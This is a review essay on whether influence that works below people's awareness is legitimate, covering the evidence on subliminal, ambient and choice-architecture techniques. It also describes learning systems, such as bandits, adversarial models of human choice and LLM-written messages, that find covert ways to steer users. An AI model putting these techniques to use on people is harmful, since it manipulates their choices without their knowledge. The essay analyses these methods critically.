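# The Legitimacy of AI Influence That Works Below People's Awareness

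## What does it mean for influence to work below awareness?

Hidden influence changes what someone chooses, believes or feels without that person noticing every part of it. Shopkeepers, advertisers and governments used it long before computers existed. AI systems can use it too, because many everyday decisions now pass through them. Software picks the order in which a shop lists its goods, the posts that fill a feed, and the words in which an assistant gives advice. Susser points out in *Invisible Influence* (2019) that algorithms increasingly determine both which options people have and how those options look.

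Whether influence below awareness is legitimate depends on whether the influencer is entitled to influence that person in that way. This is separate from whether the influence works or does good. Suppose a mother secretly arranges her adult son's social life to keep him from a bad marriage. Even if she succeeds and is right about the marriage, he can still object that she had no right to interfere.

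### Four things a person can miss

"Below awareness" is a vague phrase because a person can be unaware of several things. One is the stimulus, meaning the sight, sound, smell or touch that influences them. For example, a bakery might let a faint trace of vanilla drift onto the pavement, and passers-by might slow down in response without noticing the smell.

A person can also perceive the stimulus and miss its effect. For example, a dinner guest sees the host top up her glass each time, but because the glass never empties, she doesn't know how much she has drunk.

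Then there is the matter of how the influence works. A shopper may know perfectly well that the shop chose a price of £9.99 to make the thing look cheap, and may admit to falling for it, without being able to say why a penny should make any difference. (The usual explanation is that people lean on the first digit.)

Finally, people may be unaware of the aim behind the influence, or of who has that aim. A friend praises her gym and urges you to join. You hear the praise, feel it persuading you, and understand how enthusiasm persuades. But she hasn't told you that the gym gives her a free month for every person she recruits.

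Psychologists divide up the subject in a similar way but leave out the influencer's aim. Chartrand (2005), in *The Role of Conscious Awareness in Consumer Behavior*, asked researchers to specify what consumers are unaware of, and separated the feature of the surroundings that triggers an automatic process, the process itself, and its outcome. The aim is reasonably left out, since an automatic process doesn't require an influencer. Hot weather, for example, can make people irritable without anybody wanting it to. But when someone is influencing a person, the aim may be what that person would most like to know.

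Susser describes a case from research on health apps. When the Garmin Connect app detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed her a graph of the drop beside a list of ten healthy work habits, one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. She could read every word and see that the app was meant to change her habits, but the commercial purpose was hidden.

There is also a difference between influences people cannot notice and those they could notice but don't. People can't hear a sound outside the range of human hearing however hard they listen, but they can hear the music in a café if they stop to listen. Most digital influence is like the music. Susser borrows an old observation from the philosophy of technology, that people who are skilled with a tool stop noticing it. Someone hammering attends to the nail and thinks about the hammer only when it fails. Similarly,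 practised users reading an on-screen menu think about the food and seldom consider that the menu has been arranged.

### A wide definition of "subliminal"

In psychology, "subliminal" usually refers only to a stimulus that a person doesn't notice. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) describe this standard definition in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* and argue that it is too narrow. Under the standard definition, a subliminal stimulus is above the objective threshold, so it is strong enough to affect behaviour, but below the subjective threshold, so it is too weak for the person to be aware of having perceived it. Researchers have evidence of a subliminal effect when people report perceiving nothing but still behave differently from people who received no stimulus.

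The gap between the thresholds varies. People differ in how sharp their senses are and in how sure they want to be before they report having seen something, and one person's senses vary with tiredness and divided attention. Strictly speaking, then, an image is subliminal only for a particular person at a particular moment.

In one experiment that fits the narrow meaning, sensors recorded a car's energy consumption, and faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt conveyed it to the driver. The data suggested that fuel economy improved significantly on the routes with feedback, including among drivers who said they had not noticed any vibration.

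The definition that Bermúdez and colleagues propose is much wider. A technique is subliminal, on their account, if it aims to influence behaviour in ways that will probably leave the person unaware of any one of these:

1. the attempt to influence;
2. how the influence works;
3. what the attempt does to the person's decisions, or to the way the person forms values and beliefs.

The phrase "any one" matters a great deal. The sentence before the paper's definition suggests that the method and the effects must both escape notice, but the definition itself joins its clauses with "or", and the examples support that looser reading.

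In an experiment on personality-targeted advertising, Facebook users whom software had classed as extroverts saw a make-up retailer's advert with the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", while those with low predicted extroversion saw "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Adverts that matched the predicted personality brought 50% more purchases than untargeted ones, although Bermúdez and colleagues note that other researchers have doubts about the study's methods. Users knew they were seeing an advert, and some may even have known that it had worked on them. Bermúdez and colleagues still consider the technique subliminal, because users had no way of telling that a guess about their personality had selected the line they saw.

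People can read a whole message and still not notice how it influences them. The ride-hailing company Uber has told drivers, "You are $6 away from making $40 in net earnings." The $40 target is arbitrary, but it makes logging off feel like a loss, which tends to motivate people more than the prospect of a gain. The driver may not notice this tactic or that it kept him working an extra hour. Similarly, in a 2014 experiment, changing the order of the same 30 search results shifted voting preferences by more than 20%. All the participants could see the results, but a large proportion were unaware of the intervention.

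Bermúdez and colleagues define the word this broadly because of an argument about autonomy, which they take to involve having values that are really one's own and being able to guide one's actions by them. Someone whose actions have drifted away from her values can try to correct them only if she notices the drift. This holds whether she missed a faint vibration or a software program's inference about her character. Bermúdez and colleagues therefore ask influencers to give people the opportunity to learn that someone is trying to influence them, how the attempt works and what it is doing to them. People who do not care to look need not.

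The second clause is where the definition looks weakest. Hardly anyone could explain how a jingle or a well-timed smile works, and a definition that covers every influence with an obscure mechanism covers most influence. Bermúdez and colleagues have three replies. First, the question arises only for AI systems that bear on people's decisions, which excludes software for compressing video or automating a factory. Second, a technique is a procedure that predictably produces its result, which excludes accidental influence. Third, a technique can meet the definition without being banned. The 2022 draft of the EU's AI Act, which they were interpreting, prohibited subliminal techniques only where these materially distorted someone's behaviour and caused harm or were reasonably likely to. EU guidance on the finished law uses wording similar to theirs. None of these replies quite excludes the jingle,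 whose effect is predictable enough. The definition works better as a filter for picking out systems that deserve a closer look, which is roughly how they use it. The next step in their decision procedure is to ask whether the technique significantly reduces a person's capacity to form values or guide action, and they call for a risk assessment only if it does.

The aim has no clause of its own here either. A user who takes the sleep programme for impartial health advice presumably counts as unaware of an attempt to sell her something. The friend with the gym membership is harder to fit in. You know that she is trying to get you to join and how she is doing it, and you could say afterwards that she talked you into it, but you don't know that she gets a free month if you join. It therefore helps to treat the aim or party behind an influence as a fourth item.

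None of this establishes which hidden influences are wrong. Accounts of manipulation differ on whether it has to be hidden. Bermúdez and colleagues describe problematic manipulation as influencing people "illegitimately", but do not say what makes an influence illegitimate.

### Three families of intervention

Hidden influences also differ in what the influencer changes. Subliminal interventions, in the narrow sense that the word will have from here on, add a stimulus too brief or too faint for conscious perception, like the vibrations in the car seat. ("Subliminal learning" in machine learning is a different subject: it is the name for one language model passing a trait to another through training data that never mentions the trait, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe.)

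Ambient interventions change people's surroundings, such as the light, sound, scent or general mood of a feed. People perceive these things but rarely connect them with what they do next. Rogers, Hazlewood and colleagues (2010), in *Ambient influence*, installed twinkling lights and other displays in a workplace to encourage people to take the stairs instead of the lift. People said they were not aware of having changed their behaviour, but logs of their behaviour showed a significant change. The researchers wanted people to see the displays and reflect on them, so people were unaware only of the effect. The evidence for that unawareness is what people told the researchers, and they may have noticed a change and forgotten it, or not thought it worth mentioning.

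Choice architecture is the way options are presented to the person choosing: their order, their wording, the effort each one takes, and the default, which is what happens if the person does nothing. The term comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose stock example is a cafeteria where people tend to take whatever is at eye level. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or much changing the incentives. Moving the fruit to eye level is a nudge, but taxing the cake is not, because a tax works by changing the incentives.

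Susser asks what would happen if a cafeteria rearranged itself for each person who came in. A cafeteria manager couldn't do this, but websites and apps do it all the time, and they can show the same person a different arrangement an hour later. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this a hypernudge, a nudge that is tailored to a person and keeps changing as data about them comes in.

A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives or steers users into decisions they would not otherwise make. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a study of about 11,000 shopping websites, credits Brignull with coining the term in 2010. Some dark patterns are in plain view, such as a subscription that takes six screens to cancel. *Dark Haptics* (2025), a paper on manipulative vibration in phone interfaces, reports that people disagree about exactly what the term covers, and quotes one definition that applies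 "regardless of the designer's intent". Bermúdez and colleagues, by contrast, define subliminal techniques by their aims.

The difference matters when software does the designing. An optimizing system tries variants of its output and shifts towards whatever scores best. The company that runs it may want only a higher score and never find out which trick produced it. Bermúdez and colleagues count one such case as subliminal, in which a system arrives at its messages through personalisation and repeated A/B testing, showing different users rival versions and keeping the more effective one. Apparently it is enough for them that somebody set out to maximise influence, even if nobody chose the method.

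### The food-ordering app

One example can carry all of this. Imagine a food-ordering app run by a learning system, an optimizing system whose score is the company's earnings per visit. The company earns most on one dish, a noodle soup. A user opens the app at seven in the evening, hungry and undecided, and the system has four ways of making it likelier that she orders the soup:

- (a) It can flash a picture of the soup for a few milliseconds.
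- (b) It can change the background music.
- (c) It can reorder the menu for her, with the soup at the top.
- (d) It can have its assistant word suggestions in the soup's favour, so that the soup is "rich and slow-cooked" and the salad is "also available".

The flash is subliminal and the music is ambient. Menu order and wording are both choice architecture, though the assistant doesn't fit the category perfectly, because it can answer questions as well as arrange options. The table shows the user's likely state of mind in each version.

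| Version | The stimulus | Its effect on her | How it works | The aim or party behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Flashed image | Misses it | May feel a craving, with no idea of its source | Unaware | Unaware that anyone is trying anything |
| (b) Music | Hears it | Probably unaware | Unaware | Probably takes it for decoration |
| (c) Menu order | Sees the list, but not that it is hers alone | Probably unaware | Unaware | May suppose the order reflects popularity or her own taste |
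| (d) Assistant's wording | Reads every word | Often aware: "it talked me into the soup" | Partly aware | May suppose the advice is for her benefit |

Only (a) uses a subliminal technique under the narrow definition, but all four probably do under the definition that Bermúdez and colleagues propose. Case (d) would count mainly because she cannot tell why the assistant chose those words.

The menu row is hard to classify. The user sees the whole list, so in one sense the stimulus is in full view. But she is steered by the difference between this order and the others she might have been shown, and she only ever sees one. People in a cafeteria see the same counter and can talk about it, whereas two users of the app would have to compare their phones, and would need some reason to think of doing so.

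In the assistant's case, the last column matters most. She knows that she is getting a recommendation, as she would with a waiter, and she can ask for the reasons. If she also knew that the system was scored on the company's earnings, she would be missing very little, except perhaps that this phrasing had worked better than several others in tests on people like her.

These placements are for a typical user and can change with the user or the circumstances. Someone who builds such apps would suspect the menu at once. If the phone lags and shows the picture for half a second, version (a) becomes an ordinary advertisement for soup.

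## Do stimuli and surroundings that people do not notice change what they do?

In September 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, told a press conference that he had secretly advertised to audiences at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. He said that during showings of *Picnic* a device had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen every five seconds, too briefly for anyone to read. Over six weeks, he said, popcorn sales rose by 58% and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. A report in the trade paper *Advertising Age*, reprinted in *Advertising, Subliminal*, put the audience at about 45,000 people and each flash at up to 1/3,000 of a second.

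Vicary never published the study. Vokey's *Subliminal Messages* describes two tests of the technique by other people. An independent research company tested Vicary's machine and found no increase in sales of either product. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Call Now" 352 times during a popular Sunday-night programme, and nobody rang the station. About 500 viewers wrote in when asked to guess the message. None guessed correctly, and almost half said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty.

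In a 1962 interview Vicary admitted that he had done no research beyond what he needed to file a patent, and that his data were "too small to be meaningful". Vokey concludes that the cinema study apparently never took place. But according to a BBC account quoted in Boing Boing's *Testing subliminal advertising (again)* (2015), the cinema's manager told a trade paper that the experiment had no impact. This suggests that Vicary ran some kind of experiment, though the sales figures are worthless either way.

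By 1962, Britain, Australia and the American broadcasters' association had all banned subliminal advertising "sight unseen", according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*. When the American association first asked its stations to hold off, in November 1957, it worried in a memo (quoted in *The Subliminal*) that people would lose "conscious control over their acceptance or rejection of the messages". The bans were less foolish than they sound, because one can object to an attempt to take away that control without knowing whether it succeeds. But the episode also left many people believing that the technique was powerful, and there was no evidence for that.

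### How to tell that somebody did not notice

In experiments on hidden influence, showing that people were unaware of a stimulus has caused more trouble than showing that their behaviour changed.

The obvious way to find out whether people noticed a stimulus is to ask them. In 1884 the philosopher Charles Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow tested whether they could feel tiny differences in pressure on their fingertips. Even when they were convinced that they were only guessing, they were right more often than chance would predict. They may have detected the difference unconsciously. Or, as Vokey says of experiments like this, they may have had a faint impression and been too cautious to call it anything but a guess.

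A forced-choice test deals with the caution. Suppose an experimenter flashes either a square or a diamond, hundreds of times, and the participant must name one of them every time. The experimenter then works out how often she said "diamond" to a diamond (her hit rate) and how often she said "diamond" to a square (her false-alarm rate), converts both to positions on a standard bell curve, and subtracts:

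d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The result, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well she can tell the shapes apart. If she says "diamond" for 60% of the diamonds and 60% of the squares, d′ is zero. She favors the answer "diamond", but her answers carry no information about which shape was on the screen. If she says "diamond" for 69% of the diamonds and 31% of the squares, d′ is about 1.

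A score near zero on an awareness test can also come from a test too short to detect awareness. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes a pooled analysis of 67 learning experiments. In each experiment, the awareness test had found nothing significant and the researchers had concluded that people were unaware. The pooled data showed a small but clear amount of awareness. The average test had a statistical power of about 0.2, so it would have detected awareness of that size roughly one time in five.

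Getting a whole group of people down to zero is difficult, and many researchers have taken a short cut. They test everybody, then keep only the participants who scored at or below chance on the awareness test, and look at how those people behaved. Shanks shows with a simulation why this goes wrong. He invented 200 participants, each with a single quantity S, which stands for how much of the stimulus that person took in. S has an average of 1, and zero means taking in nothing. It drives both the behavioural score X and the awareness score Y, and each score also contains random error, e:

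X = 100S + 30eₓ  
Y = 0.3S + eᵧ

This model contains no unconscious process. Apart from error, someone who took in nothing would score zero on both measures. The average behavioural score was 101 overall and 64 among the "unaware" participants, those with an awareness score of zero or less. A researcher would normally report that 64 as an unconscious effect.

The reason is that the awareness score is mostly noise. People who score badly on it have, on the whole, been unlucky, and they are no more likely than anyone else to be unlucky on the behavioural test. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Shanks gives an extreme case, in which the awareness test is a coin toss. Half the participants would be classed as "unaware", and on average they would show the full behavioural effect.

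Selecting individual trials has a similar flaw. In *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which participants named a briefly flashed shape and then rated how clearly they had seen it. On trials given the lowest rating, "no experience", participants still named the shape correctly 59% of the time. Over all trials they were right 68.8% of the time (a d′ of about 0.98), so the shapes were far from invisible. Schmidt and colleagues want the field to give up this kind of selection. They were responding to *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), in which 32 researchers tried to agree on good practice and discussed ways of correcting for the error.

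Schmidt and colleagues do think that unconscious processing exists. They prefer evidence from experiments in which a flashed shape speeds up or slows down a button press. Under some conditions, the shape becomes harder to identify while its effect on the button press grows, and a single conscious impression probably couldn't produce both. But pressing a button a fraction of a second sooner is very different from making an everyday choice, such as ordering soup.

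The best-known sceptical review of unconscious influence on decisions is Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). They argued that a test of awareness should be reliable, ask about the information that actually drove the decision, come as soon as possible after it, and give people the same cues they had when they decided. Few studies met these criteria, and Newell and Shanks found "little convincing evidence" of unconscious influence on decisions in the areas they reviewed. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that the measures of awareness were often poor, but replied that the review understated the evidence.

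This dispute matters more to psychologists than to the user of the food-ordering app. If she half-saw a flicker, she would count as partly aware under a strict test, and a theorist would be right not to call the effect unconscious, but she still would not know that someone had tried to sell her soup.

### Flashed words and self-help tapes

In the 1980s Americans bought large numbers of cassettes that supposedly carried inaudible advice underneath the music. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested some of them in a 1991 trial described in Scientific American. They gave 237 people tapes of classical music with hidden messages meant to improve either memory or self-confidence, and secretly swapped the labels on half of the tapes. People listened daily for five weeks. The tapes improved neither memory nor self-confidence. But participants who believed they had a memory tape thought their memory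 had improved, and those who believed they had a confidence tape felt more confident, whichever tape they actually had. Expectation may also explain why viewers wrote to the Canadian broadcaster about their hunger.

Later experiments were more successful, and they suggest where Vicary's idea might have been partly right. In 2001 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues flashed the words "cola" and "drink" at students during a computer task. The students became more likely to ask for a drink, but no more likely to ask for cola. Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus suspected that Coca-Cola was too familiar for a flash to have any further effect. In 2006 they used Lipton Ice, an iced tea that people considered thirst-quenching but seldom their first choice, and flashed its name for 23 milliseconds at a time while volunteers did an attention task. The volunteers then chose between Lipton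 Ice and mineral water.

In a second experiment they also gave half the volunteers something salty beforehand.

| | Chose Lipton Ice after the flashes | Chose it without them |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | more than 80% | 30% |
| Not thirsty | about half | 20% |

According to a Scientific American article by one of the experimenters, the flashes influence only thirsty people. These percentages don't fully support this, since people who were not thirsty also seem to have shifted, though by less. In a 2011 follow-up, the effect appeared only in thirsty people who liked the tea and did not drink it regularly.

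Other experiments fit this pattern. In one from 2009, tired people tended to favour whichever invented brand of dextrose pill had just flashed on their screen. *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words* (2018) found that people drank more after seeing happy faces than after angry ones, especially if they were thirsty, though they reported no difference in mood. The influence seems to act only briefly, and on something the person already wants.

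Even this probably overstates the effect. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* cites a pooled estimate for subliminal persuasion of about r = 0.06, which means the messages account for less than half of one per cent of the variation in what people did. The drink experiments found much larger effects, perhaps because they met the right conditions and perhaps because journals are more likely to publish small studies when the results are striking. All of them took place in laboratories, where people watched a screen and made their choice immediately afterwards. None tracked what the volunteers later bought, and the experimenters think a subliminal television advertisement is unlikely to affect a shopping trip days later.

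### Scent, music and the mood of a feed

Researchers have studied ambient influence outside the laboratory, but one of the most quoted experiments took place inside one. In 2005 Rob Holland and colleagues asked 56 students to list five things they planned to do in the next few days. Half of them sat in a room that smelled faintly of citrus cleaner, which none reported noticing. In that group 36% (about ten of 28) planned to clean their homes, compared with 11% (about three of 28) in the other room. The researchers did not find out whether any of the students actually cleaned.

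The studies of music took place in real businesses. In 1993, customers at a wine shop bought the same number of bottles whether it played classical music or pop, but they chose more expensive ones when it played classical. Diners at a restaurant spent an average of $45 with classical music, $40 with pop and $39 with none. In a British supermarket, French wine sold better when French accordion tunes were playing, and German wine when German brass bands were. Very few shoppers could say afterwards whether they had heard any music. By Newell and Shanks's standard, this is weak evidence that they were unaware of it, because they may have heard the music while choosing and forgotten it by the time they were asked.

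A stronger reason for caution is that similar findings fared poorly when researchers checked them. Psychologists once reported that many small cues in the surroundings change behaviour, an effect called priming. Seeing pictures of money, for instance, supposedly made people less helpful. Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, report that 62% of ordinary studies of money priming had positive results, compared with 11% of studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance. Registering plans makes it harder to leave a failure unpublished or to pick the best of several analyses. Another popular claim was that a picture of watching eyes makes people more generous, but a large review found no overall effect.

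Shanks and Vadillo mainly challenged research that used a photograph of a woman winning a race. In one experiment, call-centre fundraisers who saw it raised nearly 30% more money. A review of eight such workplace effects found an average effect of d = 0.68. (Cohen's d, which differs from d′, is the gap between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations.) Yet a much larger body of research on openly set goals finds an effect of only 0.34. It would be very odd if a picture worked twice as well as telling staff what to aim for. When Shanks and Vadillo assembled a fuller set of 13 studies, they found signs that failures had gone unpublished. Latham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*, stand by the effect and say that an independent researcher found that publication bias made very little difference to it.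 But even the fuller set covered only 683 people, and the comparison with open goals remains a strong reason for doubt.

For a week in January 2012, Facebook showed some users fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer of the negative ones. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). The experiment covered 689,003 people, none of whom knew they were in it. Those who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own, by about one word in every thousand. In a sample that large, the effect (d = 0.02) was very unlikely to be chance, but it was too small for any user to notice. The researchers pointed out that across all of Facebook it would still add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. However, they counted words rather than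 measuring feelings directly, and someone whose friends sound gloomy may tone down a cheerful post out of tact.

Lighting has also been tried on Stratumseind, a street of bars in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands. The city and its partners installed cameras and sound sensors and varied the colour and brightness of the street lamps, hoping to calm people before fights broke out. Fights are fairly rare, and the weather, the football and the number of police change from one weekend to the next, so a quiet month under softer light on a single street proves little. People tend to cite Stratumseind for the idea rather than for any measured fall in violence.

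### Menus, letters and defaults

There is much more evidence on choice architecture, but researchers disagree about how much of it to believe. *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect of about d = 0.43. With an effect of that size, the average person in the nudged group would do more of what the nudge encouraged than about two-thirds of people who were not nudged. Mertens and colleagues also found signs that unsuccessful studies were missing.

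In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maximilian Maier and colleagues, including Shanks, estimated that the average would be 0.04 if the missing studies were included, with a plausible range that began at zero. The title overstates this finding, because results varied a great deal between studies, and an average near zero leaves room for some nudges that work well among many that do nothing. The correction also depends on a statistical model of which studies are missing, and nobody can check the model against those studies.

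For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of selective publication by obtaining the complete records, including failed trials, of two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes to government communications. Across 126 trials and 23 million people, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication.

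The 1.4-point figure is probably the best single estimate of an ordinary nudge's effect in everyday life. Most of these trials, though, changed the wording or design of letters and emails, which people opened and read. They provide little evidence about defaults and none about whether anyone noticed being nudged.

Menu order is closer to what the food-ordering app does. In *Nudge to nobesity II*, Eran Dayan and Maya Bar-Hillel (2011) changed the order of dishes on menus, once in a laboratory and once in real life. Dishes were up to twice as popular at the top or bottom of their section as they were in the middle. Newell and Shanks use this study to illustrate how position might influence diners without their knowing it.

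They are still wary of the idea because of an older experiment with stockings. Shoppers who compared four identical pairs tended to choose the one on the far right, praised its quality, and denied that its position had influenced them. Newell and Shanks suggest that the shoppers looked from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. If so, "quality" was an honest answer because they had been judging quality, and position mattered only because it determined which pair they saw last.

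That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the shoppers decided unconsciously, but it doesn't address the concern that someone may have arranged the stockings on purpose. A shopper can explain her reasons accurately and still not know that the same reasoning would have led her to a different pair if the stockings had been arranged differently.

Flashed words have worked in the laboratory on people who, like the noodle soup company's user, were hungry, undecided and about to choose. But no one has shown that they work elsewhere, and an ordinary phone screen, which refreshes sixty times a second, can't show a picture for less than about 17 milliseconds. Image changes that software finds for itself are a separate case. A few small studies in shops and restaurants suggest that music might nudge the user towards a more expensive dish. Of the company's options here, moving the soup to the top of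 the menu has the best evidence. For the assistant's wording, the relevant evidence is the experiments on covert persuasion by chatbots.

Suppose the rearranged menu does no better than a government letter and adds 1.4 percentage points to the soup's share of orders. Out of every thousand users, 14 more would order soup, and no user could tell whether they were one of the 14. With a million orders a day, the company would sell 14,000 extra bowls daily.

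## What does a learning system add to hidden influence?

Anyone could think of putting the soup at the top of the menu. A learning system can find arrangements that nobody would think of. The method is a loop:

1. Generate variants of what users see, such as twenty orders for the same menu.
2. Show each variant to some of the users.
3. Record what those users do, as a score. To keep things simple, let the score here be whether a user buys the soup.
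4. Update the estimate of how well each variant scores, and show the better ones more often.
5. Personalise, by keeping separate estimates for different kinds of user, such as people who open the app after midnight.
6. Repeat, with new variants that resemble the winners.

The people who build the learning system choose the score and which parts of the screen can vary. They don't have to decide how the system will influence people, or even intend any influence beyond what improves the score.

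### Twenty menus and a million users

Suppose the software shuffles the food-ordering app's menu into twenty versions. Nobody knows at the start that 11.5% of users will buy the soup when they see menu 14, compared with 10% for each of the other nineteen.

Finding menu 14 is harder than it sounds, because luck moves the figures too. If the true purchase rate is p and n users see a menu, the measured rate will typically miss p by about

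√(p(1 − p)/n)

With a true rate of 10% and 1,000 users per menu, the typical error is nearly one percentage point. The luckiest of nineteen ordinary menus would then score about 11.7%, so menu 14 could easily lose to it. With 10,000 users per menu, the typical error falls to 0.3 points and the luckiest ordinary menu reaches only about 10.6%, so menu 14 stands out.

A plain test of that size takes 200,000 users, and 190,000 of them see an inferior menu. A bandit algorithm shows inferior menus to fewer users by shifting traffic towards the variants that are scoring well while it is still collecting data. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to decide how long to keep trying them all. In a common version, Thompson sampling, the software keeps a curve for each menu that shows which purchase rates are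 plausible given the results so far. The curves start wide and get narrower as data come in. For each new user, the software draws a purchase rate at random from each curve and shows the menu with the highest draw.

With just two menus, one might have sold 100 soups and the other 115 after 1,000 users each. The curves would still overlap a good deal, and the second menu would win about 86% of the draws, so about 86% of the next users would see it. If the totals after 10,000 users each were 1,000 and 1,150, the first menu would win fewer than one draw in a thousand, so the app would almost never show it, even though nobody had decided to drop it.

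Once the software has settled on menu 14, every million users buy 115,000 soups instead of 100,000. The first million users buy fewer than 15,000 extra soups, because some of them have to see the losing menus. A plain test followed by a switch to menu 14 would add about 12,000 sales among those users, and a bandit would add somewhat more.

No user could notice this. Someone who opened the app a hundred times would buy the soup eleven or twelve times instead of ten, and chance alone typically changes that count by three in either direction.

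The company may not understand much more than the user does. Its records hold a menu number, a count of viewings and a count of sales. Menu 14 might list the soup just after an expensive steak, which makes the soup look cheap. The salad might have dropped off the bottom of smaller screens. Or menu 14 might be easier to read, so people who would have liked the soup all along can now find it. All three would produce the same score, so the loop is as likely to select a trick as an improvement. Over months, it could even select menus that make people fonder of noodles. The company could run further experiments to find out which explanation is right, but it has little commercial reason to. Even its product manager might not know whether menu 14 exploits customers.

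People used to have to write the message variants, which limited how many a system could try. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), a paper on software that encourages exercise, notes that most bandit systems choose from a small, fixed set of templates. In the design it proposes, a bandit picks the type of message and a large language model writes the words, so a user could receive a message that no person has read before.

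### Practising on a model of people

A bandit learns from live users, and each bad guess loses a sale. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead began by training a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task, using records of people who had played it normally. They then trained a second program, the "adversary", to steer the first one's choices. The adversary could train on this artificial player hundreds of thousands of times before it was used on a person.

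In their first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. After each choice, they saw a smiling face if they had won a cent and a sad one if they had not. The adversary set in advance which squares would pay, aiming to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply give the target more. Even so, 157 people recruited online chose the target 70% of the time, rather than the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

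Dezfouli and colleagues worked out how the adversary did this only afterwards, by watching it play against the artificial player. It tended to assign rewards to the target when the player was about to choose it, and to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it. Some players tended to return to the target right after an unrewarded try at the other square, and the adversary put the other square's reward on that next turn. Nobody had programmed these tactics. They were also specific to people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm managed only 58% against the model of human players. People saw every face that their own choices produced, but not whether the other square would have given a reward, much as the app's user never sees the other nineteen menus.

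In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols, and people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round a person received 20 units and could hand over any part of them. The experimenters tripled that part, and the adversary chose how much to pay back. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained it to earn as much as possible, it paid back generously at first, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. A second version, trained to even out the two sides' earnings, narrowed the gap. Both versions used the same model of human investors, so a company that has such a model can retrain the adversary for a different aim without studying people again.

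A later contest on the two-choice task suggests that people can also find the kinds of weaknesses that machine learning finds. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited researchers to compete at biasing people's choices, to see whether mathematical models of choice would beat psychological principles. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that their entry won. They wrote its rules by hand, on the hunch that people like regularity. The favoured option gave rewards in a steady pattern while a player kept choosing it, and the pattern stopped when the player chose the other option.

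Players chose that option 69.8% of the time, almost exactly what the trained adversary had achieved. They won no more than they would have by choosing at random, and the players who were least biased towards either side won the most. (The contest itself ran on a loop. As results came in, the organisers used a bandit-type method to send more of the 3,000 or more participants to the schedules that were working best.)

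Two separate groups of researchers have found decent evidence that an algorithm can steer people in this task. There is no evidence here that a learning system steers people more strongly than a good psychologist could. Its advantage is that the same method worked on three different tasks without anyone needing a hunch about any of them. The stakes were also tiny, since participants had no reason to care which square they clicked, whereas someone who dislikes soup has a reason to scroll past it.

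### Pictures adjusted to fool a classifier

A related method has a faint effect on human eyesight. Researchers can fool an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, by making small changes to a photograph. They calculate how each pixel affects the classifier's confidence, then shift every pixel's value slightly in whichever direction makes the wrong label more likely. The classifier may then label a bear as a truck, though a person still sees a bear, perhaps with a little noise. A limit called ε sets how much any pixel's value can change on a scale from 0 to 255.

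*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that such changes could also bias people who saw the pictures under time pressure. In the first experiment of *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), 38 people saw each picture briefly, followed by a high-contrast pattern, and chose between the true label and the one the changes favoured, such as dog or cat. The changes were fairly large (ε = 32). People's error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher than when the experimenters flipped the same changes upside down.

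Three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, used smaller changes (ε from 2 to 16) and no time limit. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Sometimes the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette. People picked the version that the classifier favoured more often than the 50% expected by chance, by about 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. Even at ε = 2, in the experiment with the oddest questions, they picked that version 52% of the time. A neural network that was not used to compute the changes picked it 85.3% of the time.

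Researchers disagree about how to interpret this kind of result. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and classifiers fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for factors such as superficial colour cues and the answer options. Veerabadran and colleagues have a fairly good reply to part of this. In one experiment they showed the same pair of pictures and changed only the question, and people's answers changed with it, so they weren't just picking the sharper picture. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) states that nobody has found a true adversarial example for human vision. That is compatible with a lean of two percentage points, since people made few mistakes when they simply had to label a single altered picture.

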